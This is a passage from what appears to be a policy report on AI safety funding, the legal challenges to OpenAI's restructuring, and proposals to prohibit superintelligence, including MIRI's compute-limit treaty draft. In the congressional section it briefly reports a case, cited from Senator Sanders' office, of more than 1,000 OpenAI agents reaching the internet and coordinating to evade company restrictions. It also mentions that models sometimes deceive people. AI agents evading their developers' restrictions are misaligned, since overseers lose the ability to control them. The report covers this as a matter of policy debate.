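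In October 2026 Coefficient and Good Ventures said that by default they would keep no stake in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. This partly addresses the suspicion by removing a direct financial interest in those investments, but it does not address the influence of friendships or of donors who sincerely believe that AI companies can be responsible.

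### How tax status steers donors

US tax law gives large donors another reason to avoid lobbying groups, one that Open Philanthropy mentioned when it rejected CAIP. If a deduction saves a donor 35 cents on every dollar given, a $100 gift to a 501(c)(3) research nonprofit costs the donor $65, while a $100 gift to a 501(c)(4) lobbying group costs the full $100. The lobbying group would have to do about 54% more good with the $100 to be as good a use of the donor's money.

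Many institutions face a higher barrier, because foundations, corporate matching programs and donor-advised funds (charitable accounts holding money already set aside for giving) often cannot give to a 501(c)(4) at all. The former CAIP employee estimated that this makes about 38% of US giving unavailable to such groups. A 501(c)(3) that gives too much money to lobbying groups can also endanger its own tax status. Even the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had supported CAIP several times, announced in 2025 that it would place limits on its grants to 501(c)(4) groups.

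These rules restrict a lobbyist who wants modest testing standards as much as one who wants a ban on superintelligence. But much inside work needs little or no lobbying, so deductible gifts can pay for it. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, does not fund 501(c)(4) groups. It argues that philanthropists can instead help government testing bodies such as CAISI, which need outside experts to carry out even their basic duties. A group that wants Congress to pass a particular bill will need non-deductible money much sooner.

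### How much the largest funders gave

AI safety giving rose steeply after CAIP closed. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field. Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. It said the work was urgent because AI that transforms society might arrive within a few years. It had also begun approving grants faster, in one case 12 days after the first conversation.

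The other figures in the table come from the November 2026 edition of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, which warns that many of its numbers are best guesses. The last column also draws on the former CAIP employee's review of public grant lists in 2025.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 | Known grants to 501(c)(4) advocacy groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion expected | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
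| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million to $75 million | About $200 million expected | None published |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million | $63 million recommended | CAIP, Encode, Center for AI Safety Action Fund and others |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million expected | No list of AI safety grants published |

Sources count different things. Manifund adds up two public funds, one of which covers catastrophic risks more generally, to get Coefficient's 2025 total of $409 million. Its two figures for Longview also differ, and the $200 million figure comes from hiring materials that Longview has since removed. Together, the four funders expected to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. These sums exclude donations to candidates and super PACs.

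None of the four publishes separate totals for inside policy work and public campaigns, so outsiders can't tell exactly how they divided their money. Most of the grants Coefficient describes are for research. In September 2026 it highlighted $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organization, more than $70 million for the research lab Redwood Research, and $68 million for Epoch AI. Its public grants database omits some large grants, including the one to Resolution. Coefficient also funds inside policy work, such as the Horizon fellowships in government offices, and it recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington. CAIP's director estimated that Coefficient spent more than $100 million a year on AI governance, but he thought most governance money went to academic-style research.

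Longview is harder to assess. Its fund for frontier AI supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, but only donors receive reports on its private funds. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that this lets those funds support confidential projects. That may suit a group that wants to work quietly with officials, but it also means critics can't check whether Longview favors such groups.

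The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". By 1 November it had not published a list of the grants. Its stated interests are biological and cyber defenses, the safety of AI models, and the effects of AI on young people. They do not include campaigning for limits on AI companies.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund, the main alternative to the largest funder, was the most open to groups that want to restrict AI. Tallinn long paid for the fund alone, and Manifund lists "speed limits", off-switches and liability laws among his priorities. Moskovitz, whose foundation supplies most of the largest funder's money, joined him for the main 2026 round and contributed $29 million alongside Tallinn's $34 million.

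The chief executive of the organization that runs that round acknowledged confusion, delays and backlash from some evaluators, and said the organization had not processed some applications that evaluators had recommended. It does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI, or to work with people who spread messages advocating violence. The first restriction could easily exclude some protest groups, but the organization has not said whether it did. It asked outside groups, including the Center for AI Safety, for non-binding opinions on 30 to 35 contested grants.

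PauseAI's budget is far smaller than these sums. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes put its spending at under $600,000 since 2023, for work in more than 15 countries. That total excludes PauseAI US, a separate organization. Spread over about three years, it averages roughly $200,000 a year, an eighth of CAIP's annual budget. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for 2025 totaled about 170 times that average.

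PauseAI had enough money to last until October 2026 and was asking for more. Da Rui and Fournes argued that politicians who accept the case for action still need voters who will reward them for it, and that a movement must exist before a crisis gives it an opening. They acknowledged that funders might doubt the value of public opinion or fear that a mass movement would polarize the issue. PauseAI's small budget is not evidence for or against those concerns, but it makes the group's results a poor test of what a well-funded public campaign could do.

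People who favor blunter advocacy gained some influence over grants in 2026. Soares and Yudkowsky are among the fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, as is Scott Alexander, who had defended Open Philanthropy and Anthropic against Soares and Yudkowsky's allies. According to Manifund, the platform expected to distribute about $45 million in its first round, with Tallinn and Moskovitz again among the donors. By 1 November, Lightcone Commons had not published which groups would receive the money.

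## Legal challenges to OpenAI's restructuring, 2024 to 2026

Because OpenAI began as a charity, it was already subject to charity law, even without new AI legislation. In 2024 it set out to free its business from the charity's control. Critics then asked judges and state attorneys general to hold it to its founding purpose.

### A charity in control of a company

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit that would not operate "for the private gain of any person". By 2017 they had concluded that building AGI would take more money than donors would give. In March 2019, about a year after Musk left the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. It capped investors' returns, and any profit above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

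The caps were very high. According to the history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Microsoft could receive up to $20 billion for the $1 billion it invested in 2019. Its $10 billion investment in 2023 could return up to $60 billion, and that limit was to rise by 20% a year from 2025. After ten increases, the limit would be about $370 billion.

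Safety advocates cared more about who controlled OpenAI. The nonprofit's board managed the business and owed its duties to humanity, so in principle it could hold back a profitable model it thought dangerous. OpenAI had also promised in its charter to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first, and to help that project instead. No federal AI statute placed a comparable duty on any developer.

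In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against shareholders' returns. The PBC would run the business, and the nonprofit would become a minority shareholder and pursue charitable work in health care, education and science. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by the critics' coalition Not For Private Gain, argued that state attorneys general would lose nearly all their power over OpenAI's business, because that power comes from overseeing charities, and that only shareholders could act if the company ignored its mission.

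Some critics were more concerned about the money. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Markup (2025) that California should investigate how large a premium a for-profit OpenAI would owe the charity. He had estimated the premium at $30 billion or more.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in federal court in August 2024. He had given OpenAI about $38 million, on the conditions, he said, that it stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. The law may treat a gift made for a specific charitable purpose as a charitable trust, which the recipient must use for that purpose. Musk claimed that OpenAI had breached such a trust. He also alleged fraud and unjust enrichment, and his AI company, xAI, joined the suit with antitrust claims.

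Enforcing a charitable trust is mainly the attorney general's job, but California also lets people with a "special interest" in the trust sue. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled that a donor who had set a trust's terms qualified. She rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk had given up any such interest by donating through intermediaries, including donor-advised funds. Musk lost a separate claim about self-dealing because the statute reserved such claims for insiders, the attorney general and people the attorney general had authorized. A safety group that had never given OpenAI money would have found it even harder to sue.

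Musk asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to block the restructuring until trial, and the judge refused on 4 March 2025. Her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) called it a "toss-up" whether his emails had created a trust. But she agreed that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit does "significant and irreparable harm", and she offered a fast trial on that claim. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in *What the Headlines Miss About the Latest Decision in the Musk vs. OpenAI Lawsuit* that this mattered more than Musk's defeat. Lovely was right that the judge took the central claim seriously, but wrong to attribute her hesitation to Musk's standing, which she had accepted for the purposes of that motion.

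The harm she described was financial. Donors had taken tax deductions for gifts that might end up building a private business. She made no finding that the restructuring would make AI more dangerous, so although the order was encouraging to safety advocates, it was not really based on their concerns about safety.

The case also made some awkward documents public. In November 2017, after Brockman and Altman had assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit structure, Brockman wrote in his private notes that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". He wrote that if they became a for-profit three months later, "then it was a lie". In 2018, Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. The judge ruled in January 2026 that the dispute should go to trial.

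### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI's lawyers argued first that Musk's donations were unconditional. No contract or gift agreement recorded any conditions. A gift for an institution's general purposes does not create a trust, and the lawyers said Musk had supported OpenAI's general mission.

They also argued that OpenAI had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind in a very expensive race, The Decoder (2026) reported. Musk had taken part in the 2017 discussions about raising more capital and had proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors that Musk "didn't get his way at OpenAI" and sued only after founding a competitor, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. OpenAI also said that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, and argued that this should count against him even if his claims had merit.

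The third argument was that Musk had known about the for-profit for years. Altman sent him a draft term sheet in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk complained publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk answered that the change had been gradual and that he could not have seen its full extent until 2023. The 2019 draft stated that investors "should never expect a profit", and nothing in the court record suggests that Altman told him OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit.

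OpenAI said the charity would gain from the restructuring. It called Musk's lawsuit baseless and part of a pattern of harassment, and described its foundation as "one of the best resourced nonprofits ever" (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). In OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), its lawyers told California that other critics had "serious misconceptions" about its charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

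The argument about capital strongly supports having investors, but it gives less support for ending the nonprofit's control. Microsoft had committed more than $13 billion under the old structure, and when OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit kept some of the powers that the 2024 plan would have removed.

### The verdict

After a three-week trial in Oakland, a jury of nine rejected Musk's claims on 18 May 2026, finding that he had sued too late. The jurors deliberated for less than two hours and did not get past the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The trust claim had a three-year time limit, so a suit filed in August 2024 was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021.

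The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding and dismissed the claims as untimely (Fortune, 2026). If Musk had won, the judge could have ordered OpenAI and Microsoft to pay OpenAI's nonprofit up to $150 billion (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk had also wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* reports that he dismissed the result as a "calendar technicality" and insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity. As he said, the jurors had not ruled on the merits, so they had neither accepted nor rejected his accusation. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult.

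The verdict also showed a weakness in relying on Musk's case, which depended on what he had known as a donor and when. A case brought by an attorney general on behalf of the public would not have depended on that.

### Encode's brief and the letters to attorneys general

The youth organization Encode was the first safety group to join the dispute in court. In December 2024 it asked to file a friend-of-the-court brief supporting Musk's request to block the restructuring. Encode argued that the public had a strong interest in keeping such powerful technology under a charity legally bound to put safety first. It also said that an ordinary for-profit would have little reason to keep the charter's promise to stop competing.

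Because Encode was not making a claim, it needed no standing of its own, but it also could not demand evidence or appeal. In March 2025, the judge denied the injunction in an order that did not discuss Encode's arguments.

Other critics went to the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Anyone may write to these officials, but only they can decide whether to act.

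On 9 April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. Later that month the Not For Private Gain coalition sent an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Its organizers included Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018, and lawyers from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. They argued that OpenAI's plan contradicted its charitable purpose and would remove the legal safeguards that held the company to it.

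On 5 May OpenAI dropped its plan to separate the nonprofit from the business. The nonprofit would keep control of the new public benefit corporation, but OpenAI would remove the caps on investors' profits. A week later the coalition wrote to the attorneys general again to say that this was not enough.

### The terms of October 2025

Both attorneys general agreed in late October not to oppose the restructuring, in return for a long list of commitments. The main ones in the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are these:

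- The nonprofit alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. It can halt the release of a model even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the PBC's. The first chair under the new structure was Zico Kolter.
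- OpenAI must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the PBC's mission or control.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The table is based on Not For Private Gain's comparison of the three structures.

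| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Managed the business | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors and must approve safety decisions |
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Perhaps 9% to 19% | 26%, plus the warrant |

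Not For Private Gain judged the outcome a "substantial improvement" on the 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It objected that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board, so they were largely supervising themselves. The agreement requires only one more nonprofit director without a PBC seat within a year. It also noted that the rule putting the mission first does not explicitly cover lobbying, where commercial interests may also conflict with safety, and that OpenAI has not published the September 2024 document setting out the safety committee's full powers. Finally, it warned that the warrant could tempt the nonprofit to favor speed, because the warrant pays out only if the company grows enormously.

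Shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any year. This threat looks smaller than the others because, if the nonprofit voted its 26% against a removal, about nine-tenths of the remaining shares would have to support it.

A larger gap is that the nonprofit keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which the memorandum leaves the nonprofit's board free to give up. The attorney general would get notice of a change of control but no automatic veto. California could still go to court, but the agreement gives outside groups no right to enforce it.

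Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. Its board tried once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. That episode suggests that a formal power to remove executives has little effect if staff and investors side with the executives. A power to delay one model's release might be easier to use, since the board would not have to replace the company's leadership.

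### Subpoenas to critics

While negotiations continued, OpenAI used subpoenas in the Musk case to demand documents from critics outside the lawsuit, who had to comply or object. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to the home of Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel. In a post on X that October, Calvin said OpenAI had asked for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate critics while Encode was supporting a state AI safety bill.

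Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had backed Musk in court and that it was reasonable to ask who funded the group and whether it had coordinated with him. Calvin said Musk had nothing to do with Encode's work. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on "mission alignment", wrote publicly that the episode "doesn't seem great".

Kwon's explanation accounts for the questions about Encode's links to Musk, but less easily for the requests for messages to legislators about a state bill, or for the subpoenas to groups that had taken no part in Musk's case. NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits received subpoenas, including the San Francisco Foundation, which had helped organize the petition to Bonta. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog group called The Midas Project, said that insurers refused to cover it after the subpoena became known, which can be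 a bigger problem for a group that size than handing over the documents.

### What pressure changed the plan

None of the critics won a court order against the restructuring. The attorneys general obtained the concessions, and they had begun looking at OpenAI before most of the advocates got involved. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024 in response to news of the plan. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in October 2025 that his investigation had lasted a year and a half, according to a statement reproduced by TipRanks. Jennings's review began two months after Musk sued, but both inquiries predate Encode's brief and the open letters, so some kind of review would almost certainly have happened without them.

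Advocates are more likely to have influenced what the officials asked for. Jennings and Bonta could have concentrated on getting the nonprofit a fair price, but they also secured a safety committee with power over releases and made the PBC adopt OpenAI's charter. Not For Private Gain had pressed for safeguards of this kind, and it found that the terms met many of the concerns in its May letter. Still, Jennings had her own reasons to protect a mission in OpenAI's founding documents. Her office also credits OpenAI's change of course in May to its own "engagement and prompting" and Bonta's.

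Musk may also have contributed, partly by accident, to OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control. The judge offered a fast trial two months before that decision. In February 2025, Musk had also led a bid of about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. *Not For Private Gain* cites a *Financial Times* report from that month that OpenAI was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit, possibly to fend off a takeover. OpenAI may therefore have made the decision partly to protect its management from Musk.

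Musk's bid damaged his claim to be defending a charity. The judge remarked that it undermined his argument that the transfer of OpenAI's assets would cause irreparable harm. To separate the public question from his business interests, she offered a quick trial on the issues that were urgent for "public, not private, considerations". Encode had more difficulty separating itself from those interests because it had filed in support of his motion, and OpenAI could present the two as allies. The groups that wrote only to the attorneys general did not have to defend Musk's motives, although some of them also received subpoenas.

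Unlike the nonprofits, Musk could force OpenAI to produce internal records, because he was a donor with standing and a great deal of money. But the judge did not quote Brockman's notes in a ruling until January 2026, nearly three months after the attorneys general agreed to let the restructuring go ahead.

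## The call to prohibit superintelligence, from October 2025

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is both "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". The prohibition would bind every developer, whereas charity law could restrain only OpenAI, which came to terms with two attorneys general that same month.

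The institute's 2023 pause letter used GPT-4 as its limit, so it was fairly easy to see whether a lab had complied. The new Statement had no end date, but it concerned systems that did not exist yet, so a lab could keep training its next model and maintain that it would fall short of superintelligence.

### Who signed

Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories on launch day, and the Future of Life Institute announced more than 15,000 that evening. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave a count of 32,214 in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety later put it above 50,000. By July 2026 the Statement's website showed 71,390, more than twice as many as signed the 2023 letter. That total included 5,000 from an identical petition by the campaign group Ekō. A list of open letters on the Future of Life Institute's site appears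 to give 134,015, with no explanation for the difference.

The range of signatories was more unusual than their number. The launch release, cited here from a later online copy (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026), names the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell alongside the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Former officials included Susan Rice, national security adviser under Barack Obama, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Two evangelical leaders and a papal adviser on AI signed, as did Prince Harry and Meghan, the actor Stephen Fry and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The release names none of the lab heads who had signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023.

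Mark Beall, the lobbyist who had recommended "smart guardrails" to lawmakers, also signed. He wrote that superintelligence without proper safeguards could be "the ultimate expression of human hubris". According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Nate Soares would have written a different statement but supported this one because he did not want small differences to divide people who mostly agreed.

The signatories disagreed about what the statement meant. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that experts "want to ban" superintelligence. Russell called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The text allows both readings. Someone who expects scientists to solve the safety problem soon can treat it as a safety requirement, while someone who expects the work to take decades is in practice supporting a very long ban.

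### The poll

The institute also commissioned a poll from Bryson Gillette, which surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points (*Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought "superhuman AI" should never be developed, and 34% thought it should be developed only after confirmation that it could be controlled and made safe.

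The institute added these together to get its headline figure of 64%. By coincidence, 64% also supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers prove it safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). Some 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and only 5% wanted developers to go "as quickly as possible".

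Tegmark used the last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". This is a stretch, because the 95% includes people who were unsure and roughly 11% who thought companies should develop superhuman AI through normal business processes. It is fairer to compare the 64% who wanted proof of safety or no development at all with the 16% who were content with normal or faster development, and this still shows a large majority for caution.

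The wording probably made that majority larger. Few people will object to waiting until something is safe. The pollsters also described superhuman AI as able to outmaneuver human organizations and improve itself, and told people that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within "months or even weeks". They did mention "enormous benefits", and respondents rated reasons for and against building it, including curing disease and human extinction. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published results, people had just been thinking about extinction when they were asked whether anyone should build the technology.

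Some respondents who worked in AI must also have agreed with incompatible proposals, since 52% of them supported unrestricted development and even more supported heavy regulation. But ignorance doesn't seem to explain the caution. Of the respondents who knew most about what AI could already do, 72% wanted proof of safety or no development, compared with 49% of those who knew least.

None of the published questions covered whether people would accept a halt lasting decades, inspectors in data centers, or the use of force against countries that refused to stop. The poll is good evidence that Americans were wary of superintelligence in 2025, but weak evidence of whether they would support an enforceable ban.

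### What a prohibition would need

The Statement's website defines superintelligence by how well it performs compared with humans. Inspectors could not enforce a ban on that directly, because by the time a system passed such a test, somebody would have built it. They need to measure something earlier. MIRI, the nonprofit that Soares leads, published a detailed proposal in November 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggested limiting the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model:

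- Training with fewer than 10²² operations would need no approval.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would need approval, and inspectors would monitor the training.
- Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, as would further training of an existing model with more than 10²³.

These limits are strict. About 30 models, starting with GPT-4, had been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about 4 × 10²⁴, four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

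To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the world's AI chips are. Under the draft, anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and about two years to reach 10²⁴. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore evade the monitoring quite easily, but it would be a very slow way to break the ban.

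New chips are relatively easy to track, because Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML alone makes the machines TSMC needs. Finding chips already sold would take sales records, data on electricity use, surprise inspections and intelligence work.

Counting operations alone is not enough, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁴ in about two years, and developers could train it legally. The draft would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think inspectors could enforce the restrictions through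 interviews and whistleblowers, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Narrow uses such as medical diagnosis and self-driving cars would remain legal.

The plan depends on China taking part. By its estimate, if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. The plan proposed a council, initially of the two countries, that would decide unanimously. Inspectors from both would be present at monitored training runs. Other countries would join later, under pressure from sanctions if necessary. As a last resort, members could carry out targeted cyber or military attacks on facilities developing superintelligence. A member could leave after 12 months' notice, but the others could first make sure it was no longer able to build superintelligence.

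The halt might last for decades. The authors suggest lifting it once researchers have spent years solving alignment problems and agree on which methods work, and once there are strong controls on misuse. They considered and rejected a short pause in which AI systems would do the alignment research. They argued that early systems might not be capable enough for this work and that more capable ones might not be trustworthy.

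They also admitted that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, advised against taking smaller steps first, but the November proposal includes a series of them. The United States and China would begin by promising not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure. They would then set up secure channels between officials and notify each other of major training runs. These steps are close to the "AI deal" that Brundage and Werner had recommended to the Trump administration, so people who disagree about a ban could work on them together.

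Delay would make the plan less effective. It was expected to be technically sufficient "if implemented today", meaning in late 2025. Once someone has trained a model that can do much of the work of AI research, governments will have to control how people run existing models as well as limit training.

### Support in Congress

ControlAI was making the case against superintelligence to British legislators, but few members of the US Congress took a position as strong as the Statement's. Zvi Mowshowitz lists Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, among the signatories. In his accompanying comment, Beyer asked developers and policymakers only to "consider the potential danger", a milder request than the text he had signed.

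Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, called for an outright ban on superintelligence on 3 September 2026, after a summer of incidents at the labs. He was the first prominent American politician to do so, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). His office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* cites a case in which more than 1,000 OpenAI agents reached the internet and coordinated to evade the company's restrictions, which OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover.

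Other politicians talked about the risk without supporting a ban. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wanted an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". At the United Nations that month, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said "whoever wins superintelligence wins", as quoted in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

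Three bills are relevant, but only the last would ban superintelligence.

| Bill | Date | Main provision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley) | Introduced 29 September 2025 | A federal program to evaluate advanced AI | Sent to committee |
| AI Data Center Moratorium Act (Sanders) | Introduced 25 March 2026 | No new data centers until Congress passes an AI safety law | Sent to committee |
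| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Unveiled 23 September 2026 | A ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI | No bill number when unveiled |

The first, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), predates the Statement and would put the Energy Department in charge of the evaluations. It had one cosponsor from each party, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). A year later Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were urging congressional leaders to hold a vote on an AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

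Sanders promoted the data center bill partly by quoting lab leaders. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, notes that Demis Hassabis would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. But halting construction is a crude way to prevent superintelligence, because companies could keep training models in the data centers they already have.

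Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, joined Sanders on the ban. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Development of the most advanced systems would stop until the department had written safety rules, after which companies would need its approval to release such systems. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

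The bill is broader than the Statement. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". Read literally, this might cover some models already in use. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities such as deceiving people, which Scher and colleagues say current models sometimes do. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI, but courts would need a clearer definition to know which systems it bans. The sponsors' summary also gives no conditions for ending the ban, so someone could consistently sign the Statement and oppose the bill.

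Several employees of AI companies endorsed it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, thought an "existential catastrophe" was the most likely result of the current path. The bill was still unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). Congress had not passed any of the three bills by early December 2026.

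### Objections and replies

Critics can reasonably ask who would decide that the Statement's conditions had been met. Yann LeCun and other eminent researchers reject the premise that superintelligence threatens extinction, and the text doesn't specify how many scientists make a "broad" consensus or how to measure public buy-in. The organizers said they wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argued that such a statement need not ask for a particular policy. This is a fair defense of an open letter, and more precise wording would probably have lost some signatories. But the Statement leaves the difficult choices to whoever drafts the law, and Sanders and Casar made choices that many signatories might not have accepted.

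The Statement also has no means of enforcement. MIRI's draft does, but its methods raise the worry that the enforcing authority could itself become dangerous. The draft would concentrate computing power in supervised sites, track researchers and permit attacks on countries that had never joined. Its council could hardly condemn the United States or China, because it decides unanimously.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, and propose narrow mandates and transparency to limit the danger. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an obedient superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. But they also think that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obedient, which weakens this argument and leaves their case for accepting the risk of abuse resting mainly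 on the danger of extinction. On military force, MIRI argues that a frightened government might attack a rival's data centers anyway, and that inspections and a procedure for settling disputes would give it alternatives.

Advocates of more modest measures object on tactical grounds that talk of a ban could make officials less willing to listen to anything else. The Center for AI Policy had reported such a reaction from congressional staff. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but he did not endorse their bill and called for "a more measured approach". Casar said that some people, including in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the domestic pause would not depend on one.

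The Future of Life Institute answers that a prohibition leaves room for useful AI. In its launch release, it presents the signatories as calling for controllable tools in health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development". But general-purpose AI would develop far more slowly under MIRI's draft, so this reassurance applies better to the Statement than to a ban strict enough to work.

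The ban could also become a partisan cause. The Statement's organizers had recruited Bannon and Beck as well as Rice, but the first bill to ban superintelligence came from two leading progressives. In September 2026, Sanders did speak at an AI conference that Bannon also attended. Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives saw the ban as a priority for potential Democratic presidential candidates. This may bring the ban more attention, but it gives Republicans in Congress little reason to support it.

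## Access and campaigning in the United Kingdom, 2025 and 2026

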